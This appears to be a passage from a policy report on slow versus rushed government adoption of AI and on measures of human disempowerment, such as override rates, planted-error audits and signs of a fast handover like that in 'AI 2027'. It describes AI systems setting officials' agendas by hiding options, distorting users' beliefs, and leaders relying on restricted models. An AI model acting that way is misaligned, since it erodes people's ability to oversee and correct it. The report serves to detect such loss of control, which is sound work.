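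Security approval causes a similar delay. Brookings describes a process built for software that seldom changes. Officials assess a system at a single point in time, and a major change can trigger a new assessment, but AI companies now update their models every few weeks or months. Permission for some ways of collecting public feedback on a new system takes six to nine months.

Agencies also lack people who could tell a good system from a bad one. In 2024 the federal government advertised 318 technical jobs that mentioned AI. From the start of 2025 to March 2026 it advertised only 160 full-time jobs that required AI expertise. Many of the specialists it had just hired were still on probation, which made them easy to dismiss. Of the systems in use whose origins agencies disclosed, 72% involved contractors.

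Officials have little to gain from going faster. A caseworker who tries a new tool and wrongly refuses a claim may have to explain herself to a judge, a risk she avoids by working as before. Brookings suggests that DOGE made officials more reluctant by linking AI to job cuts, since few people will help install a system they expect to replace them.

The work also differs from what METR tests. A program either runs or fails within seconds, so a company can train a model on millions of attempts. The man with the back injury may wait a year for an appeal to establish whether the agency should have paid him, and most people who are wrongly refused never appeal. The agency therefore has no reliable set of right answers for training or checking a model. A 50% time horizon is also the length of task at which a model fails half the time. A programmer can discard a failed attempt and try again, but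 an agency that did this with people's income would soon face lawsuits.

### If slow diffusion is normal

The best-known explanation of why this lag might last is Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). It distinguishes between advances in AI methods, the products people build with them, and adoption, which is only as fast as people and organisations change their habits. Factories had electric motors for decades before output rose much, because owners first had to rebuild the factories around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be even slower where mistakes are dangerous, and they think much of this caution is justified.

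The American record fits their account well so far. Agencies have many pilots but few systems that make decisions, and the obstacles are budgets, approvals and staff, not weak models. If this continues, governments will have years to notice mistakes and pass laws, and the resistance that Jedlička expects would have time to form. Agencies such as benefits offices would then hand over decisions more slowly than the fast scenario assumes, even if superintelligence arrived on schedule.

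The comparison with electricity is imperfect because AI could help agencies adopt it, whereas electric motors couldn't help rebuild factories. An AI agent could convert an agency's old records, write the software that connects its databases and fill in the security forms. Those jobs account for much of the delay, so better AI may shorten it. It would do much less to reduce officials' fear of blame or to change laws that require a person to decide. Ministers can also take advice from a chatbot without waiting for their agencies to adopt AI.

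### If the lag ends in a rush

In April 2025, Vaintrob also expected governments to take up AI slowly, but she thought the delay was dangerous. Private employers were four times as likely as public ones to mention AI in job advertisements, and the gap was widening. She argued that the same lag matters more as progress speeds up. If capabilities double every year, an agency 18 months behind has tools about a third as capable as the best, but if they double every 3.6 months, its tools are only 1/32 as capable.

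One outcome she fears is a government too weak to govern AI. Companies would do consequential things that regulators couldn't follow or check, and would gain influence over the state as its suppliers. This is the absent state that Bullock and colleagues describe, and it could happen without the government delegating anything.

The other is a rushed handover. Pressure to automate builds while an agency does little, until a crisis or a new administration makes it act at once. It then buys whatever is available, with less testing and no experienced staff. By then, the systems are more powerful and fewer companies sell them.

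This warning depends on how much models improve while a government waits. Suppose the benefits agency decides 100,000 claims a year. If it starts early, AI settles 1,000 claims in the first year, then 5,000, 15,000 and 50,000 in the next three. AI gets 8% wrong at first, and the agency halves that rate each year by fixing the problems it finds. Over the four years, AI makes 1,080 wrong decisions. If the agency instead waits three years and then hands over 50,000 claims at once, AI makes 4,000 wrong decisions in a single year if the error rate is still 8%. If better models alone have brought the rate down to 2% by then, AI makes 1,000 wrong decisions, slightly fewer than with the early start.

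The danger of adopting AI quickly therefore depends on whether the mistakes come from the model or from the agency's rules and records. The Robodebt scheme suggests they come from the agency, since better software would not by itself have made officials question how they averaged people's income. An agency finds such faults by trying a system on a few cases and listening to the people who complain.

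A handover can also be rushed without a crisis. In October 2026, an IT official at the US Agriculture Department called keeping a human in the loop "untenable", according to *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026). The pressure in that case comes from losing the people who would have done the checking.

Vaintrob wants governments to adopt AI faster, but she acknowledges that steady adoption could make officials less alert to the risks, and that rival countries might see it as a threat and speed up too. She recommends measures that make adoption both faster and safer, such as hiring technical staff and putting records in order. She also suggests teams of AI experts whom agencies could borrow at short notice in a crisis, and private or foreign substitutes for key government functions in case the state becomes ineffective. This last proposal is much harder to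 accept, because a company that could take over a government's work in an emergency would have the kind of power over the state that she warns about.

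## Early signs that would confirm or count against the scenarios

Kulveit and colleagues proposed three measures of whether people are losing influence over the state: how complex legislation has become, how large a part AI plays in law, policymaking and security, and whether elections and other democratic mechanisms still change outcomes. Each follows from the slow scenario, but each is hard to quantify without producing a misleading number.

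### Why the proposed measures are hard to take

Complexity is the easiest sign to measure, since software can find every exception and cross-reference in a disability law within seconds. But tax codes confused most taxpayers long before AI, so a longer law is weak evidence of anything new. AI might even make a long law easier to use by telling a claimant with a back injury which paragraph covers him. A better sign is whether people can still work out how the rules will affect them. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, an online essay, suggests that people are more disempowered when they are less able to predict how a system will behave. An agency could test this by asking caseworkers and claimants' advisers to predict the decisions in the same number of real files each year, without using AI, and recording how often they are right.

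AI's part in policymaking leaves few traces. Marsh (2026), in *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, recounts how observers worked out a formula that fit the odd tariffs the Trump administration announced in April 2025, some of them on very poor countries. They then found that several chatbots gave the same formula when asked how to fix trade deficits. The match is reasonable grounds for suspicion, but an official could have thought of the formula without AI, and most policies contain no numbers that outsiders can analyse in this way. Military secrecy makes AI's role in security even harder to trace. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control might shrink too subtly for anyone to notice until people had already given up their authority, and argues that researchers first need a formal definition of what they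 are looking for.

To judge whether votes still change outcomes, a researcher needs to know how much votes changed outcomes before AI. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* argues that a wrong estimate of how well institutions served people before AI would distort every conclusion based on it. Democracy was also declining for reasons other than AI. *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience* cites data in which 45 countries were becoming more autocratic in 2024 and only 19 more democratic. A researcher who found governments less responsive after that date could easily blame AI for a decline that was already under way.

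Comparing agencies within one country would avoid some of this. If a new government has promised to loosen the disability test, researchers could count the months until the agency refuses fewer back injury claims. They could then compare that with how long an agency that uses little AI takes to carry out another of the government's promises.

### Attempts to measure disempowerment

Moon and Boudreaux, researchers at the American policy institute RAND, write in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (2026) that no widely accepted measure existed in April 2026. Their proposal uses the mathematics of group decisions. A coalition is "decisive" if its members can settle a question by agreeing, and "minimal" if losing any one member would end that power. The researchers would track how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs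 to them.

On a panel of five officials who decide disability appeals by majority vote, any three members form a minimal coalition, so there are ten such coalitions, all human. If AI systems take two of the seats, people still have a majority, but only one of the ten coalitions is all human. If AI systems take a third seat, no coalition is all human, and the two remaining officials need at least one AI vote to win. The measure therefore detects a loss of human influence while people still hold most of the seats.

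It works less well when software decides what the panel votes on. Five people could hold all five seats, and all ten coalitions would look human, even if an AI system chose which appeals reached them. Moon and Boudreaux include this "agenda control" among the ways people lose influence. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls it the subtlest, because people would never learn about the options the AI left out. He suggests watching how often people override AI, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks one system handles. Niu would also look for shorter lists of options, evidence that outsiders can't audit, and weaker ways to object. In June 2026 the RAND team was still developing "agency audits" to test how a new model affects human decision-making, so its work so far offers a method but no measurements.

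Sahoo (2026), in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, offers five indicators, including how often people challenge AI recommendations and how long experts stay in jobs devoted to preventing problems. The paper also gives a date, estimating that without countermeasures institutions would pass the point of no return in 15 to 20 years. That estimate comes from a simulation, not from readings of the indicators. With Sahoo's central values, the main equation is

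C(t+1) = C(t) × (1 − 0.08 × D − 0.09 × U)

Here *C* is people's capacity to challenge AI, *D* is the share of decisions they have delegated, and *U* is 1 if the capacity goes unused and 0 otherwise. An agency that delegated everything would lose 17% of its capacity each year and have less than half left after four years. But the equation has no term for hiring or training, so capacity can never rise, whereas real agencies can recruit, as GSA began to do within a year of its cuts. Sahoo's check against American budget history doesn't support the equation either, because its figures conflict. It puts spending on prevention in 2007 at $150 billion and also at about 86% of federal spending, which was roughly $2.7 trillion that year.

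The largest set of measurements concerns individuals. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used software to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude for their potential to distort users' beliefs, replace their value judgements or lead them to act against their own values. The most common severe problem was the potential to distort beliefs, which appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users themselves had rated, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the kind of user who leaves ratings may have changed.

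Two of the study's four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the other two helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*. The study can't show much about states, because a minister could hold accurate beliefs and act on her own values yet still choose from a list of options that software drew up.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) would score human agency from 0 to 1, but a single number doesn't show who has influence or over what. The paper's definition of permanent disempowerment is more useful. It requires that people have lost their influence and will never have a realistic way to restore it. A low score in one year would therefore prove little, and a government would need to track whether it could take decisions back as well as how much it controls them now.

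### An override rate, worked through

The share of AI recommendations that officials overturn, the override rate, is among the cheapest signs to collect, because software can record both what it proposed and what the official did. The rate depends on three things:

override rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

In this formula, *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* is the share of wrong recommendations that officials catch, and *f* is the share of correct recommendations that officials overturn by mistake. In the first calculation, *f* is zero to keep the arithmetic simple.

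If a benefits agency's override rate falls from 10% to 1% over some years, the fall could have either of two causes.

| | At the start | Later, if the advice improved | Later, if checking weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations that are wrong | 12.5% | 1.25% | 12.5% |
| Wrong ones that officials catch | 80% | 80% | 8% |
| **Override rate** | **10%** | **1%** | **1%** |
| Wrong decisions per 10,000 claims | 250 | 25 | 1,150 |

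The override rate is the same in the last two columns, but the agency in the last column wrongs 46 times as many people. Its managers might well be pleased with the override rate, since it would look as if the software had become very reliable.

The agency can plant errors to find out whether the advice has improved or checking has weakened. It takes 200 old claims on which independent experts have agreed the right answer, attaches a wrong recommendation to each, and mixes copies into the caseworkers' ordinary files, withdrawing them before any letter goes out. Officials will catch about 160 if the advice has improved and they still check it, but only about 16 if their checking has weakened. Dividing the override rate by the catch rate then gives the share of real recommendations that are wrong. With an override rate of 1%, that share is 1.25% if officials catch 80% of errors and 12.5% if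 they catch 8%. Twenty planted claims would be enough to distinguish catch rates this far apart, but detecting a decline from 80% to 70% would take about 300 a year.

Airports test their screeners similarly, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* proposes such tests for people who oversee AI. A commenter there gives the main limits, which are that testers tend to plant the mistakes they expect, and that a test of attention misses institutional failures, such as an agency that correctly identifies a fault but responds slowly, or not at all for fear of liability. The planted errors should therefore copy mistakes that were discovered on appeal. The agency should also plant some correct recommendations to measure *f*.

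Real officials do overturn good advice from software. Rambjer (2025), in *Prediction versus Discretion*, studied 130,705 decisions that 892 caseworkers at Sweden's employment service made in 2022, with software recommending whether each jobseeker should look for work alone or join a support programme. The caseworkers departed from the recommendation about 13% of the time. Because the service assigned jobseekers to caseworkers more or less at random, Rambjer could compare the caseworkers' results, and found that the more often they departed from the recommendations, the fewer people they got into work. The software was only modestly accurate, at 68%, when random sorting would have achieved 57%.

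The Swedish rate also reflects office rules, because some departures needed a committee's approval. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a study of American bail decisions by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. A high override rate therefore doesn't prove that human control improves decisions.

A low override rate is just as hard to interpret. Spanish police use a system called VioGén to score the risk that a violent partner will attack again, and they accept its scores about 95% of the time, officials said in The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). Of the women it rated at negligible risk, 8% reported further harm, as did 14% of those at low risk. Whether the police should have overruled those scores depends on what they could have known, and the BBC's *Police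 algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* reported that nobody had independently audited the algorithm. The 95% figure is also old. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* traces it to a 2014 study, and Spain overhauled the system in January 2025, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025).

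The Los Angeles trial shows why weak checking is a serious possibility. Gosciak and colleagues in effect planted errors by choosing in advance which of the chatbot's suggestions would be wrong. Caseworkers said they followed the suggestions about 70% of the time, and they agreed with bad chatbots about as often as with good ones. Their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy were almost unrelated to its actual accuracy (a correlation of 0.04, where 1 would be a perfect match). An agency that tracked only how often caseworkers overrode the chatbot could have replaced a good chatbot with a poor one and seen little change.

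A single rate for a whole office can also hide differences between cases. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, read transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they ignored middling scores but paid attention to extreme ones. An agency should therefore plant errors especially among the extreme scores, where staff are most likely to rely on the machine.

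### Eight signs to watch

The table sets out eight signs. The last belongs to the fast scenario, and the others mainly to the slow one.

| Sign | What it tests | How to measure it | Latest reading | What would count against the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommendations that officials overturn | Whether officials control what they sign | Override rate, with planted errors | About 13% in Sweden in 2022, according to Rambjer | Officials keep catching most planted errors |
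| Binding decisions with no named official | Whether AI decides alone | Share that no person approved, leaving out fixed-rule software | Governments rarely publish one | The share stays low as AI improves |
| Options that reach ministers | Whether AI sets the agenda | A second team lists options without AI | No published figure | Ministers often choose options the AI left out |
| Revenue from wages | Whether the state needs its citizens' work | Taxes on wages and workers' spending, as a share of revenue | No direct figure, but American workers' share of income is at a record low | The share falls for years, yet services and rights hold up |
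| Staff able to do the work unaided | Whether a government could take decisions back | A yearly test on real files with the AI off | 49% on difficult questions among nonprofit caseworkers, a baseline from Gosciak and colleagues | Scores hold steady for years after adoption |
| Policy change after elections | Whether votes change outcomes | Months from a new government to the promised change in decisions | No published comparison of agencies with more and less AI | Agencies that rely on AI change just as fast |
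| Wrong refusals that appeals put right | Whether citizens can correct the system | Experts re-decide a random sample of refusals | No published figure | The share put right holds steady or rises |
| Restricted models that advise heads of government | Whether leaders depend on AI that outsiders can't test | Months between a leader's first use and public release | No published figure | Leaders use the same models as the public, from rival companies |

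A fall in tax revenue from wages would show only that a state needs its workers less. The slow scenario also predicts that such a state will treat them worse, so the evidence for it would be strong if elections and appeals stopped working in the countries where that revenue had fallen most. If taxes on wages continued to fund the state, that would be weak evidence against the scenario, because it would show only that the scenario had not started.

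Unaided skill is worth testing even, and perhaps especially, where the AI works well. In a model built by researchers at MIT, very accurate AI gives people so little reason to learn that their shared knowledge can fall past a tipping point. An agency that decides 100,000 claims a year could switch the software off for a random 1% of them. At two hours a claim, that would take 2,000 hours, or one caseworker's working year. The work should rotate among all the caseworkers, because testing a single specialist who stayed in practice wouldn't show whether the others had kept their skills.

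### Signs of a fast handover

Yearly statistics would be nearly useless in the fast scenario. In *AI 2027*, senior officials come to accept almost all of Agent-5's advice within about six months. A yearly measure would give at most one reading in that time, and the next presidential election would come after the main handover. The benefits office might still have all its caseworkers, so most of the slow signs would look reassuring.

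Particular events would be more informative. The clearest would be a head of government relying on advice from a model that the public could not use. Journalists and opposition politicians could not ask it the same question, and outside experts could not look for patterns in its mistakes. President Trump's session with Grok was a milder case, because Grok was a public chatbot. A government may need early access to test a dangerous model before its release, so access alone is not alarming. The warning sign is officials moving from testing the model to asking it what to do, especially if everyone in the cabinet asks the same one. A dated register of the models that a leader's office uses would show this, if somebody outside the office could read it.

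Other events in the scenario would also be at least partly visible. AI would take over most AI research, and METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic is the latest partial measure of that shift. The government would merge rival companies into one project, or commanders would stop requiring human approval because the other side had done so. None of these events would prove that officials had lost control, but together, within a few months, they would be good reason to stop waiting for better data.

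Evidence against the fast scenario could come just as quickly. *AI 2027* depends on Congress doing almost nothing for about two months after a frightening leak. A legislature that stopped a contract or forced a company to open its records within weeks of such a leak would directly contradict that assumption. A cabinet that regularly compared advice from rival models, and rejected some of it for reasons it could explain, would also count against the scenario.

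### Signs that mislead

The number of pilots is the bad measure people are most likely to use, because it is easy to find and nearly always rises. A rise may mean that agencies are close to handing over decisions, or that they keep testing tools and never adopt them. Broad claims of adoption are just as ambiguous. According to *Governing with agentic AI*, nearly all OECD governments have adopted AI, but that could mean any level of delegation, from a search tool to a system that refuses claims on its own.

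Frequent use of AI is not a much better sign that officials are handing over decisions. In the field experiment in *Better Together?* (2025), child welfare workers could consult a risk score or ignore it, and kept full control over which families to investigate. They consulted it in at least 73% of decisions. Children's later hospital visits for conditions linked to maltreatment fell, though the workers investigated no more families overall. The workers were doing their own job better, but anyone tracking only their use of AI would see them as becoming more dependent on it.

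Announced spending on AI can be a misleading sign of how much an agency delegates. Because software gets cheaper, an agency could delegate far more each year while spending less on AI. The wages it pays people to check the software are a better sign. If that budget falls while the number of automated recommendations rises, each recommendation is getting less human attention.

Satisfaction scores can also be misleading. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower users got a thumbs-up more often than average. Officials might similarly give high marks to a system that let them avoid thinking through decisions, and claimants might praise a quick, polite answer without knowing it was wrong.

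Job titles can overstate or understate how much an AI decides. Albania's AI system Diella has the title of minister but decides nothing. Conversely, an agency could rename its caseworkers "decision-makers", give each of them sixty AI-written refusals a day to approve, and report that a human had made every decision.
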